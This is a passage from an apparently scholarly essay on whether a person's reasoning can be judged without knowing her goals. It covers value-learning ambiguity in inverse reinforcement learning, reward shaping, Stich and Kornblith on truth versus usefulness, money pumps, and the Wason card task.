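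Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that the degenerate pairs survive even if the measure also penalizes slow programs, but they only sketched the proof. For two of the three pairs, they also assumed that a planner can read the program that computes the reward function. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs but admit new ones. For example, a person could be indifferent in half of all situations and, in the other half, want only to do whatever she does.

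Even if Conjecture 9 is false, the reversed pair poses a problem that ordinary science doesn't have. A physicist can ignore a theory that contains two minus signs that cancel, because it makes the same predictions as the theory without them. A value learner can't ignore the reversed pair, even though it predicts the same behavior as the believable pair, because the learner would do the opposite of what it would do under the believable pair. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong draws a similar contrast with Dennett, who treats people as rational in order to predict them, whereas a value learner attributes preferences to people in order to satisfy them.

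### What remains unknown if people are rational

Most research on inferring goals avoids these difficulties by assuming that people are rational, or that they make random errors of a known kind. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced goal inference to computer science in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, and economists had worked on a very similar problem since the 1980s. Even under this assumption, behavior doesn't fully determine goals. In the extreme case, described in a passage quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), every action has the same score, so any behavior the observer sees is optimal.

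Noisy rationality excludes that case whenever a person clearly favors some actions, because someone who valued everything equally would choose at random. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains what is still unknown. Take any reward function and assign an arbitrary number, Φ, to each situation. Then define a new reward function by

new reward = old reward + Φ(current situation) − γ × expected Φ(next situation)

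Here γ is a discount factor, which sets how much a reward in the next period counts compared with the same reward now. The new reward function produces exactly the same behavior as the old one. The amount subtracted when a person leaves a situation cancels the amount added when she reached it, so her total changes only by the Φ of the situation in which she started, which she cannot affect. Computer scientists call this change to the reward function reward shaping.

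Suppose a man walks to a café on most Saturdays, spends an hour there and goes home, and that γ is 0.9. He may enjoy the walk, which is worth 3 to him, and not care about the café. Or perhaps he dislikes the walk, which is worth −6, but values the hour in the café at 10. The café comes one period later, so it counts for 9, and the trip is still worth 3 in total. In the formula, Φ is 10 in the café and 0 elsewhere. An observer could watch any number of ordinary Saturdays without learning which account is right.

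Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar (2002) with proving that shaping is the only ambiguity left, and Cao and colleagues (2021) with proving it in terms of inverse reinforcement learning. The result assumes that the observer knows γ, how noisy the man's choices are, and how his actions lead from one situation to the next.

This ambiguity is much milder than the one in Theorem 1, and it doesn't affect judgments of the man's reasoning. Shaping adds the same amount to what he gets and to the most he could have got, so his regret doesn't change. Two observers may disagree about why he goes to the café and still give his reasoning the same grade. But that grade depends on the noise they assumed at the start. If they had assumed that he chooses perfectly, they would have put his regret at zero before watching him.

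A nearly degenerate pair remains even here. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that the logarithm of a person's own choice probabilities is a reward function that always fits. In the cafeteria, this gives lunch A a score of ln 0.8, or about −0.22, and lunch B a score of ln 0.2, or about −1.61. The difference is 1.386, as before. Under this reward function, how much the woman values each action depends only on how likely she is to choose it.

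The ambiguity does matter for prediction. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) stress that reward functions which fit equally well in one environment can predict different behavior in another. If the café closes, a man who walked there for the coffee will stay at home, while one who liked the walk will keep going.

Economists often remove the ambiguity by assuming that they know the score of one action in every situation. In a classic model of a bus company's decisions, that action is replacing an engine, whose cost the economist takes as given. Kang calls this assumption a normalization that leaves open which preferences the model can represent. Rawat and Rust warn that it is "far from innocuous", because a wrong score can fit the observed behavior perfectly and still give wrong predictions when conditions change. Their warning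 applies to the man who walks to the café. If he goes for the coffee, an economist who assigned a score of 0 to everything he does there would conclude that he enjoys the walk, and would wrongly predict what he does when the café closes.

Experiments can reveal more. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues proved that observing a person in two sufficiently different environments determines the person's reward function up to a constant, which doesn't affect any choice. The closed café is an informal example.

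That remedy fails when the planner is unknown. Suppose the café closes and the man stays at home. An observer who assumes he is rational concludes that he was going for the coffee. An observer who allows for a contrary planner can say that he enjoys the walk, hates the café, and usually does whatever he likes less. On this account, he walked when the walk led to an hour he hated, and he stays at home now that the walk would only be pleasant. The reversed pair fits his behavior as well as the original does, and it would pass any other test of the same kind.

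The obstacle is that the observer doesn't know the planner, not that people are irrational. If he knows that β is 1, he can infer how much the woman prefers A from her occasional mistakes in the cafeteria. If she were perfectly rational, she would always pick A, and he would learn only that she prefers it. *Human irrationality* (2021) proves that in some cases rational behavior reveals nothing about a person's goals, while the behavior of someone with a certain known bias reveals them completely.

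### How far does the theorem reach?

Theorem 1 is about what someone can learn from a policy, but other evidence is possible. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. Her full house beats anything he could have except four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the four tens. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. An observer who could see that her brain was working out the odds from the cards would have good reason to think that she wanted the money.

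This is a serious limit on the theorem, and it supports the earlier suggestion that we should look inside Sally the robot to find out what she wants. But the evidence inside is hard to use. In the example, Armstrong and Mindermann write out Alice's reasoning as a short program with labels such as "player estimate". Brains have no such labels, so an observer has to work out which activity represents the cards and which represents a goal. Alice's statements about her goals don't easily solve this problem either. Her policy already includes everything she says, so the observer needs some reason to trust her statements.

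Even full knowledge of how an agent works may sometimes not be enough to tell what it wants. In a blog post, *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong described a simple machine, H, whose whole program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider flips a switch, and then to keep pressing another. Perhaps H wants to press the first button and the switch overrides its wishes, like coercive brain surgery. Perhaps it always wanted to press the second button and the switch lets it. Or perhaps the switch changes what it enjoys.

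Readers of the post objected that H has no preferences at all. One asked about the preferences of a retractable pen, which also changes what it does when someone presses a button. The same reader suggested that a reward function really applies to a machine if it works by predicting the results of its actions and choosing the action with the highest score, as a chess computer does. This is a good test for machines, and it shows that H proves little about creatures with goals. The test is harder to apply to people. They sometimes compare outcomes this way, but Armstrong replied that many of their values shift with circumstances, much as H's behavior does.

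Another response is to allow fewer planners. The planner in the proof of Theorem 1 would do the same thing whatever the person wanted, and real people aren't like that. Someone who becomes allergic to nuts stops eating them. We could exclude that planner by requiring planners to respond to a person's goals. But the reversed planner also responds to goals, in the wrong direction. To exclude it, we have to assume that people do better than that at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption normative, because it concerns what counts as a goal or a mistake and observation can't supply it. They think people rely on such assumptions whenever they judge one another, which would explain why those judgments often agree.

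One modest assumption is that people learn. A reader of Armstrong's post imagined a small child who repeatedly chooses between a cupcake and a cricket. At first she eats the cricket and cries, but by the fiftieth time she reliably eats the cupcake and smiles. If people tend to move toward what they like, this change is evidence that she prefers cupcakes, even though she began by making mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studied how much an observer can infer in this way. An observer who assumes only that the learner's average regret shrinks toward zero can identify the learner's favorite action in each situation, but generally can't tell how the learner ranks the others. Inferring that ranking requires a stronger assumption, such as noisy rationality.

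Knowing the child's favorite may be enough for someone buying her a snack, but it isn't enough for grading her mistakes, because how bad a mistake it is to eat the cricket depends on how much less she likes it. Similarly, if the forager settles on strategy C after years of practice, and we assume that she learns, we can infer that C serves her better than B. We still can't say whether a less cautious forager is making a small mistake or a fatal one. A critic of the pragmatic standard might therefore prefer to judge people's reasoning by something that doesn't depend on what they want, such as whether their beliefs are true.

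## Would a standard that ignores goals avoid the circle?

An observer who can't tell whether the forager's strategy C is a sensible precaution or a wasteful mistake could ignore what she wants and judge her by whether her beliefs are true, or by whether her beliefs and choices are consistent. Philosophers and psychologists have defended both standards for reasons that have little to do with the circle. If either works, the observer can judge her reasoning without knowing how much she minds being poisoned.

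### Why everyone has a reason to want true beliefs

Kornblith's story about choosing a toaster contains a good argument for truth, although it was unfair as a criticism of Stich's formula. A shopper who is wrong about what each toaster will do, or about how much she values the results, may buy the worse one, whether she cares about perfect toast, a low price or a color that matches her kitchen. Since everybody values something and has to choose between actions, everybody has a reason to want a mind that gets things right, even people who don't value truth for its own sake.

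Kornblith concludes that we should judge people's minds mainly by how well they arrive at the truth, and leave most of what they value out of the judgment. He allows for other requirements, such as speed, since a perfectly accurate mind that never finished its calculations in time would be of little use. He also notes that his objections to Stich overlap a good deal with those that Alvin Goldman, the best-known reliabilist, published in 1991.

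Another complaint is that Stich's standard is too broad. Kornblith says that someone who could bring about world peace by adopting a badly supported belief should do so, but that we would still want to call the belief badly supported. We can't do that if good reasoning is whatever serves all of a person's values. Stich could treat this as a dispute about words, but it is a good reason to judge accuracy separately.

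We can test the argument on the forager. Suppose she would also reject with strategy C every mushroom she would reject with B. Her 1,000 mushrooms then fall into three groups.

| How the mushrooms look | Number | Poisonous | Chance of poison | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 600 | 0 | 0% | Eats | Eats |
| Doubtful | 265 | 10 | 3.8% | Eats | Rejects |
| Dangerous | 135 | 90 | 67% | Rejects | Rejects |

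The strategies differ only over the doubtful mushrooms. Eating them all brings 255 meals and 10 poisonings, which is worthwhile if w, the harm of one poisoning measured in meals, is below 25.5. A forager who knows that 3.8% of them are poisonous can make the right choice whatever her w is. If she thinks half of them are poisonous, she will throw them away whenever w is above 1, and if w is really 5 she will lose 205 points. If she thinks only one in 1,000 is poisonous, she will eat them even when w is 100, and lose 745 points. An observer who learns that she has the proportion badly wrong can call this an error without knowing w, so Kornblith is right in this case.

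However, the argument doesn't support every kind of accuracy. The shopper has no use for a true belief about the number of screws in the toaster. We also can't use the argument to decide whether the forager should use B or C. B scored higher for accuracy because we counted each rejection as a judgment that the mushroom was poisonous, but people often throw away food they think is probably safe. Her beliefs may be perfectly accurate even if she uses C, and whether C is then a good choice depends on w.

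The observer can't see her beliefs, either. If she throws away the doubtful mushrooms, she may correctly believe that 3.8% are poisonous and have a w above 25.5. Or she may wrongly believe that half are poisonous and have any w above 1. To infer her beliefs from her behavior, he needs to know her goals, so his reasoning is circular again. He can avoid the circle if she states her beliefs, as the staff and students at Harvard Medical School did when they gave a number for the chance of disease. The standard of truth works best in such cases, provided people understood the question and meant what they said.

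### When a false belief is more useful

Stich denied that true beliefs are always the most useful ones. Labinaz retells Stich's example of Harry, who correctly believes that his plane leaves at 7:45 a.m., catches it, and dies when it crashes. If he had believed that it left at 8:15, he would have missed it and lived. Labinaz objects that the false belief would have saved Harry only by accident. The example does show that a true belief can sometimes do harm, but the objection is a good one if we are judging reasoning strategies, as Stich wanted to. A habit of remembering departure times half an hour late would make Harry miss many safe flights for every crash it spared him, so it would score badly on Stich's own formula.

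*Strategic Reliabilism* (Bishop and Trout, 2008) quotes a better example from a review by Stich, who cited research by psychologist Shelley Taylor and her colleagues on patients with HIV. Those who were unrealistically optimistic coped better, and their infection progressed more slowly. If the optimism itself slows the disease, the benefit is no accident. Kornblith's argument doesn't cover this case, because his shopper uses her beliefs to make decisions, whereas these patients would benefit from their optimism even if they never acted on it.

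The same belief can also cause harm when patients act on it. A patient who mainly wants to live longer may be better off with the optimistic belief, but one who mainly wants to arrange care for her children needs to know how long she is likely to live. An observer who doesn't know which goal matters more to a patient can say that her belief is false, but not that she would be better off without it.

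### Alternatives to truth

Stich also argued that truth is only one of many ways to pair beliefs with states of the world. In *Replies to Critics*, he describes TRUE* beliefs as mostly true, and as more useful than true beliefs where the two differ. For example, we can pair the forager's concept "poisonous" with "doubtful-looking or dangerous-looking". Her belief that a harmless but doubtful-looking mushroom is poisonous is then false but TRUE*. If she treats every mushroom she rejects as poisonous, strategy C makes all 1,000 of her judgments TRUE*. If w is 100, C also leaves her 745 points better off than B does.

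If w is 5, though, she loses 205 points with the same pairing. Nobody could recommend it to her without knowing w. Labinaz complains that Stich never describes his alternatives to truth or explains how people could aim at them. The forager's case suggests that we can describe them, but that an evaluator has to know a person's goals to choose one that serves her better than truth does.

*Relativism-pragmatism and the goals of cognition* replies to Stich that the different notions of truth don't compete, because each stands for the same aim of believing something only if it is so. On this view, the forager has merely given "poisonous" a wider meaning. She still needs to know how many of the mushrooms the word now covers would make her ill, which is a question of ordinary truth.

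According to Stich's 1991 reply to several critics, Goldman suggested that if other cultures evaluate beliefs differently, we could simply add their standards to ours. Stich answered that learning to apply a standard is different from caring about the result. He could learn to recognize which beliefs agree with a culture's sacred text, for example, without valuing those beliefs any more than before. This is a fair reply to Goldman, but it doesn't affect Kornblith's argument, which gives people a reason to care about accuracy whatever their culture.

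Harman proposed a more modest notion of truth, which applies only to beliefs that a person can express in her own concepts. Stich imagined a schoolboy who values truth in this sense and has never heard of chemical valence. A genie offers him new scientific concepts, along with beliefs that leading scientists share. The boy refuses because he can't express these beliefs in his present concepts, so they couldn't be true in the sense he values. This would be an odd reason to refuse a scientific education. But the boy could equally well want his future beliefs to be true in the concepts he will have by then, in which case he should accept.

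The philosopher William Lycan compared keeping our notion of truth to driving on the right. Another convention might work as well, but people benefit from sharing one. Stich doubted that people rely much on truth when they communicate. He added that people could modify a notion like truth in small steps, whereas a country has to change its traffic rule all at once. He and Lycan also disagreed about whether natural selection has made our ways of forming beliefs reliable, and Stich admitted that neither of them had much evidence.

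### Truth about significant problems

Bishop and Trout developed strategic reliabilism as a practical version of the standard of truth. On their view, people reason excellently when they use strategies that are reliable in a wide range of settings, don't take too much time or effort, and address significant problems. A strategy's reliability is the share of its judgments that are true, measured on the problems its user can expect to face.

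Bishop and Trout apply this to planning. People estimating how long a house move will take tend to imagine each step and add up the times, and they usually run late. Bishop and Trout recommend starting with how long earlier moves took and adjusting for anything unusual about this one. We can give this advice without knowing why someone is moving, so evaluating reasoning this way would help an observer escape the circle.

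The requirement that problems be significant is harder to apply without knowing goals. The philosopher Ram Neta suggested dropping it and judging reasoning by reliability alone. In reply, Bishop and Trout describe a man who reasons very reliably about the distance between his shoelaces, but keeps falling down stairs and forgetting to eat. They don't want to say he reasons as well as someone who is equally reliable about how to prevent a nuclear war. Most people would agree, but probably because they assume the man doesn't want to fall down stairs.

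Bishop and Trout think there are objective reasons to work on some problems instead of others, but they leave room for the view that a problem's significance depends on what a person wants. If it does, the evaluator has to know her goals. Otherwise, he needs a theory of what should matter to people, and he may judge her by concerns she doesn't share. Bishop and Trout themselves appeal to people's purposes when they say the problems of academic epistemology are significant for many people on practical and professional grounds.

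Goldman worried that Bishop and Trout's theory would condemn David Hume's brilliant essay on the immortality of the soul if its topic turned out to be insignificant. They replied that significance only determines which problems deserve attention, and that once a person is working on a problem, all that counts is how reliably she reasons about it, given her resources.

This gives goals too small a role to settle the forager's case. Whether a mushroom is poisonous is a significant question for her on any view. B gets 94.5% of the answers right and C gets 70%, so strategic reliabilism favors B even if the mushrooms can kill. Bishop and Trout could say that she should estimate the chance of poison instead of sorting mushrooms into two classes. They also accept that prudence can override their recommendations. Both replies are reasonable, but an observer still has to find out w to know which strategy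 she should use.

In an essay on Stich's work, Bishop accepted the arguments against valuing truth but defended strategic reliabilism on pragmatic grounds. He thought people can't help valuing true beliefs, even when these are against their interests, so a theory that fits this tendency will guide them better than one that conflicts with it. Stich answered that Bishop offered no evidence for the tendency, and that even if it exists, it might disappear once people accepted Stich's account of what truth is. Stich is right that this was speculation, since nobody has observed people persuaded of his account.

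Bishop and Trout have a stronger pragmatic argument. People's values vary so much that it is easier to say which strategies are reliable than which are useful. A standard based on truth can therefore offer advice that more people can use. This is a good reason to teach reliable strategies to students who want different things. It is less persuasive when the observer is judging one person, because her goals may make a less reliable strategy better for her.

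### Can we look for contradictions instead?

A test of coherence seems to need even less information than a test of truth. The observer checks whether a person's beliefs and choices fit together according to the rules of logic, probability and decision theory. Transitivity, for example, requires anyone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z to prefer X to Z.

The usual argument for this rule is that people who break it can lose money without getting anything in return. The philosopher John Broome invented a man called Maurice, who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and prefers mountaineering to staying at home. Suppose he holds a ticket for a mountaineering trip. A trader can take his money in three steps:

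1. Maurice pays $1 to exchange the mountaineering ticket for a trip to Rome.
2. He pays $1 to exchange the trip to Rome for staying at home.
3. He pays $1 to exchange staying at home for the mountaineering ticket.

He now has the ticket he started with and $3 less, and the trader can begin again. Philosophers and economists call this a money pump. *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses such arguments to defend every axiom of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. The argument against Maurice assumes only that he would rather keep his money, however much he likes Rome or mountains.

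But Maurice has reasons for his preferences. Mountaineering frightens him, so he would rather go to Rome. Sightseeing bores him, so he would rather stay at home than go to Rome. If he could go mountaineering, however, staying at home would be cowardly, and he would rather face the mountain than be a coward. For Maurice, staying at home after turning down Rome is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down the mountain. When we count these as two outcomes, his preferences form an ordinary ranking:

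1. Staying at home after turning down Rome
2. Visiting Rome
3. Mountaineering
4. Staying at home after turning down mountaineering

The trader could still get $3 from Maurice by offering the mountaineering ticket last, as a surprise. But Maurice would then be paying the final dollar to avoid being cowardly, which he cares about.

An observer who may divide outcomes as finely as he likes will never find an inconsistency, because he can treat every option in every choice as unique. The test then has the same defect as the degenerate explanation in which a woman's only goal is to act as she does. To avoid this, Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. This fixes the defect, but the observer now has to make a normative assumption about Maurice's goals by deciding whether it is rational for him to care about cowardice.

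The economist Amartya Sen made a similar point with a case retold by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*. A fruit basket reaches Mr. Polite at a dinner party with one apple left, and he takes nothing. If there had been two apples, he would have taken one. This breaks a consistency rule that adding an option should not reverse a person's preference between two others. Yet his strategy of not taking the last piece of fruit is consistent.

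Suppose a shopper prefers a cheap camera to a better one, but switches to the better one when the shop adds a third, very expensive model. His choices have the same pattern as Mr. Polite's, but many people would suspect that the shop had manipulated him. We can't tell from this pattern which of the two men is making a mistake. Sen concluded that we can't decide whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

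Coherence tests require less knowledge of goals than Stich's formula does. If the observer knows that Maurice sees no difference between the two ways of staying at home, he can call Maurice's choices inconsistent without knowing how much Maurice values any of the trips. But he still needs to know which differences matter to Maurice.

### Does incoherence cost anything?

If incoherent people usually fared badly, an observer could treat incoherence as a warning sign even without knowing exactly what they wanted. Arkes and colleagues looked for evidence of such harm. They found 107 articles on money pumps and related arguments, but no demonstration of anyone being repeatedly exploited because of intransitive choices. They also asked about 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. Respondents suggested ten studies, only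 one of which seemed worth a closer look. In that study, people placed hypothetical bets that broke a rule of probability.

The best evidence concerns preference reversals, in which people rank two things differently depending on how the experimenter asks. For example, a woman may choose lottery ticket A over ticket B, but set a selling price of $3 for A and $5 for B. Suppose she buys B for $5. A trader then offers her A in exchange for B, and she accepts because she prefers A. He then buys A from her for $3, which leaves her with no ticket and $2 less than she started with.

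Arkes and colleagues found that only four of 1,036 articles on preference reversals tested whether the reversals cost people anything. In one, people reversed their preferences 33% of the time at first, but less than 5% of the time after nine rounds in which the experimenters exploited them. In another, all but two of the 54 participants stopped reversing their preferences after three rounds.

These results show that people can learn to avoid immediate, repeated losses, but not that incoherence is harmless. Outside a laboratory, people may keep making the same mistake because nobody exploits it quickly enough for them to notice. Arkes and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence that incoherence does harm is not evidence that it does none, since many researchers may never have looked.

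Coherence is also a poor guide to accuracy. Arkes and colleagues give the example of someone who believes there is a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does. These beliefs are coherent because the probabilities add up to 100%. A person who puts the chance that HIV causes AIDS at 99.9% and the chance that it doesn't at 1% is incoherent, but much closer to the truth. The South African government once held a view similar to the first person's and delayed treatment, which researchers estimated led to about 330,000 deaths.

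Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) compared coherence with accuracy among 125 academics, almost all of them economists. They asked about prostate cancer and the PSA test, a blood test used to screen for it. They checked whether each person's estimates were consistent with one another under Bayes' rule and whether they matched the medical evidence. Coherence and accuracy had zero correlation, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. An observer who graded these people on coherence would have learned nothing about their accuracy, though the study covered a single medical decision and an unusual group of people.

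Inconsistency may sometimes help. Arkes and colleagues describe a model of an animal that has to avoid both starvation and predators. At some levels of stored energy, the choices that give it the best chance of survival go round in a circle, as Maurice's do. They also report an experiment with more than 800 people in which those who made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who didn't. Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) likewise argue in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making* that inconsistent preferences can be the best response to noise in the decision process.

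All of this research measures success by a goal the researchers chose, such as money, survival or accurate beliefs. That is reasonable in an experiment with cash prizes, where most people want to win more. But it means we can't judge people by what they lose through incoherence without first assuming what they want.

### A mistake on almost any goals

An observer can still reach some verdicts with very little knowledge of a person's goals. Suppose another forager in the first forest uses strategy D, which rejects 85 poisonous mushrooms and 100 safe ones. She eats 800 safe mushrooms and 15 poisonous ones, so her total is 800 − 15w. With strategy B her total would be 855 − 10w. The difference between them is

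(855 − 10w) − (800 − 15w) = 55 + 5w

This is positive for every w of zero or more. B gives her 55 more meals and five fewer poisonings, so it is better for her whether a poisoning kills her or only makes her ill for an afternoon. Decision theorists say B dominates D. The observer can tell her D is a mistake without estimating w.

He can't say which strategy is best for her. B is better than D on any of these values, but C is better than B if w is above 25.5. He can't even say that C is better than D unless he knows that w is above about 13.3.

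The verdict against D also rests on an assumption about her goals, although a very weak one. If w is below −11, so that a poisoning is worth more to her than 11 meals, D is better than B. Hardly anyone has such a preference, but a forager who did might well use D, and we couldn't rule out that goal from her behavior alone. Like the examiner's assumption that most of his informants do better than chance, this one is modest and almost certainly correct, but it has to be made in advance.

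He also assumes she wants the meals. If each meal is worth m to her instead of 1, B is better than D by 55m + 5w. If she dislikes mushrooms and eats them only to please her hosts, m might be −1. With w, the harm of a poisoning, at 5, D is then better by 30 points because she eats fewer mushrooms under it. B also has to be feasible for her. If it required hours of extra inspection, the time might be worth more to her than gaining 55 meals and avoiding five poisonings.

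Finally, the observer has to describe the outcomes in the way that matters to her, as he did with Maurice. Perhaps the 100 safe mushrooms she rejects are all red, and her family regards red mushrooms as sacred. With B she would eat at least 55 of them. If eating a sacred mushroom is worth −1 to her instead of 1, D is better than B whenever w is below 11. Before calling D a mistake, he has to find out whether she was only trying to eat well and avoid poison.

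## How do psychologists decide what a person was trying to do?

Like the forager's observer, psychologists who report that people reason badly have to know what those people were trying to do. Participants in an experiment don't choose the problem, so the researcher usually decides what counts as solving it. A card puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1966 shows how much can depend on that decision.

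### Four cards

Four cards on a table show A, K, 2 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter states a rule, "If there is a vowel on one side, there is an even number on the other", and asks which cards a person must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would break the rule, so someone looking for a violation should turn the A, which may have an odd number on its back, and the 7, which may have a vowel. Turning the 2 can't reveal a violation, because the rule allows any letter behind an even number. *A Rational Analysis of the Selection Task as Optimal Data Selection* (Oaksford and Chater, 1994) reports the cards people usually choose.

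| Cards chosen | Share of people |
|---|---|
| A and 2 | 46% |
| A only | 33% |
| A, 2 and 7 | 7% |
| A and 7 | 4% |

If the goal is to look for violations of the rule, only 4% of people chose correctly. That goal comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that experiments can refute a general law but never confirm it. Oaksford and Chater instead assumed that people were trying to learn as much as possible about whether the rule holds or the letters and numbers are unrelated.

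They illustrate the idea with the claim that eating tripe makes people sick. An investigator meets four people: one has eaten tripe, one hasn't, one feels sick and one feels well. Suppose that 100 people in a town of 1,000 have eaten tripe, and that a tenth of the others feel sick for unrelated reasons. If tripe always makes people sick, 190 people are sick and 100 of them have eaten it. If tripe has no effect, 100 people are sick and only 10 of them have eaten it. Asking a sick person about tripe is quite informative, since the chance of a "yes" is 53% if tripe always makes people sick and 10% if it has no effect. A well person who had eaten tripe would refute the claim, but the investigator is unlikely to find one by asking a single well person, since only one in ten has eaten tripe even if it is harmless.

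Oaksford and Chater measured uncertainty in bits, with the formula

uncertainty = −Σ P(h) × log₂ P(h)

Here h is one of the two hypotheses. Uncertainty is one bit when the two are equally likely and zero when one of them is certain. The expected gain from a question is the uncertainty before asking it minus the average uncertainty after the answer. The table shows the gains for this town, and for another where half the people have eaten tripe and half of those who haven't feel sick anyway.

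| Person questioned | Matching card | Gain if tripe and sickness are rare | Gain if both are common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has eaten tripe | A | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| Feels sick | 2 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Feels well | 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| Hasn't eaten tripe | K | 0 | 0 |

In the first town, the best pair corresponds to A and 2, the most popular choice. In the second, it corresponds to A and 7, as Popper would recommend. Whether people chose well therefore depends on their beliefs as well as their goal. Oaksford and Chater assumed that people treat the things a rule mentions as rare, and argued that doing so is sensible because most words stand for things that are rare in everyday life.

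Oaksford and Chater then pooled results from 34 versions of the task, with 845 participants. People chose the A most often (89%), followed by the 2 (62%), the 7 (25%) and the K (16%). The model's gains, averaged over a range of low frequencies for vowels and even numbers, put the cards in the same order. If people wanted information and thought vowels and even numbers were rare, most of them chose well. Turning the K was a mistake under either goal, and Oaksford and Chater allowed for it by assuming that some people choose without a proper analysis.

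### What could favor one goal over another?

Choices that fit the goal of gaining information don't show that people had that goal, because someone who simply picks the cards named in a rule would often choose the same ones. Psychologists tested this possibility with rules such as "If there is an A on one side, there is not a 2 on the other". Here the 2 card could break the rule, and people tend to choose it. Both a habit of picking named cards and the goal of gaining information predict this choice. Numbers other than 2 are common, so finding out what is behind the 2 is more useful. But the tendency to pick named cards disappeared in experiments with more realistic rules or clearer wording. This is some evidence against a fixed habit, though people might use the habit only when a problem confuses them.

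Researchers could also make vowels more common and see whether people turn the 7 more often. Someone who wants information should, but so should someone who wants to find a violation and avoid turning cards needlessly, because the 7 is now more likely to have a vowel behind it. The 2 distinguishes the two goals better, because turning it can be informative but can't reveal a violation. Most people choose the 2, so either they want information or they want to find violations and are making a mistake, and observing more choices of the same kind won't settle which.

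Telling people what to aim for gives clearer evidence. Oaksford and Chater describe an experiment in which Kris Kirby asked people to enforce the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. Each card showed either a customer's drink or age. Kirby warned some participants that they could lose their job for checking an innocent customer, and others that they could lose it for missing a guilty one.

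| Card | No warning | Warned about checking the innocent | Warned about missing the guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer | 91% | 80% | 92% |
| 19 years old | 86% | 81% | 97% |
| 12 years old | 76% | 47% | 86% |
| 4 years old | 71% | 39% | 80% |
| 22 years old | 7% | 8% | 3% |
| Ginger ale | 0% | 5% | 5% |

People mostly responded sensibly. They checked fewer underage customers when a false accusation would have serious consequences, and the drop was largest for young children, who were least likely to be drinking beer. Without any warning, 86% of people chose the 19-year-old's card, which has the same logical role as the 7 in Wason's puzzle. People clearly can look for violations when that is their goal, which makes it more plausible that they had a different goal in the original task. But they may just find bars easier to think about than letters and numbers.

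Even here the goal was partly a guess. Promising another group a large bonus for catching a guilty customer didn't have the effect Kirby predicted. He suggested that people care more about losses than gains, and that the bonus was less extreme than losing a job. That may be true, but it changes the assumed values after his prediction had failed.

The correct answer can also differ between two people considering the same rule. If a company lets anyone who works on Saturday take Monday off, a manager looking for cheats should check the people who took Monday off and the people who didn't work on Saturday. An employee looking for unfair treatment should check the people who worked on Saturday and the people who didn't get Monday off. Oaksford and Chater report that participants given these two kinds of role choose opposite pairs of cards. An experimenter who assumed the manager's goal would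 count every card in the employee's answer as a mistake.

Oaksford and Chater's account remains controversial. In their 1996 reply to critics, *Rational explanation of the selection task*, they rejected Donald Laming's claim that a correct Bayesian analysis would agree with logic. In a later review, *Optimal data selection*, they presented a revised model and concluded that some version of their model still explains the task best.

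### Choosing the goal first and revising it later

Oaksford and Chater followed a procedure called rational analysis, which the psychologist John Anderson developed. It has six steps:

1. Specify precisely what the person's mind is trying to achieve.
2. Build a model of the environment to which the mind is adapted.
3. Make as few assumptions as possible about the limits on its computing power.
4. Work out the best behavior, given the first three steps.
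5. Compare this with what people actually do.
6. If the predictions are wrong, revise the theory and repeat.

In the selection task, the goal was to choose relevant data, the environment was one where most properties are rare, and the main thing to minimize was looking at irrelevant cards. Anderson treated the assumption that people behave optimally as a hypothesis to judge by its predictions. This is a reasonable way to study the mind, but it isn't enough to judge how well someone reasons, because if a researcher can change the goal in step 6 until the behavior looks optimal, no behavior will count as a failure.

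A researcher who changes the model of the environment can check the change by counting how often things occur. Oaksford and Chater accept that their model's success doesn't prove that people are rational, since that also depends on whether the model describes the environment correctly. The same caution applies to assumptions about goals, which are harder to check because a researcher can't measure a person's goals by counting things in her surroundings.

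Resource-rational analysis also takes the effort of thinking into account. Lieder (2020) defines a rational person as one whose strategies make the best use of the mind's limited time and computing power. A quick rule that gives slightly worse answers can then be better than a careful calculation. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, present the approach as a way of understanding human thought in general. They began with the familiar problem that infinitely many mental mechanisms could produce any given observation. Assuming that people use their limited resources well rules out many of these mechanisms.

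It also introduces another unknown. Strategy D seemed to be a mistake for almost any forager, because strategy B would give her 55 more meals and five fewer poisonings. If a poisoning is as bad for her as missing five meals, B is worth 80 meals more over 1,000 mushrooms, or 0.08 of a meal per mushroom. But if B also takes more thought, and she would give up more than 0.08 of a meal per mushroom to avoid it, D is better for her. An observer who knows neither how much she minds being poisoned nor how much she dislikes concentrating can explain D in more ways than before.

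He can measure part of B's disadvantage. If B takes her ten extra seconds per mushroom, and she could otherwise gather ten meals an hour, she loses about 0.03 of a meal each time. That isn't enough to justify D. But she may also find close inspection tiring or dull, and timing her won't show how much she minds. If he assumes she minds just enough to make D the best choice, he has assumed the conclusion he was supposed to test.

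### Can these models fail?

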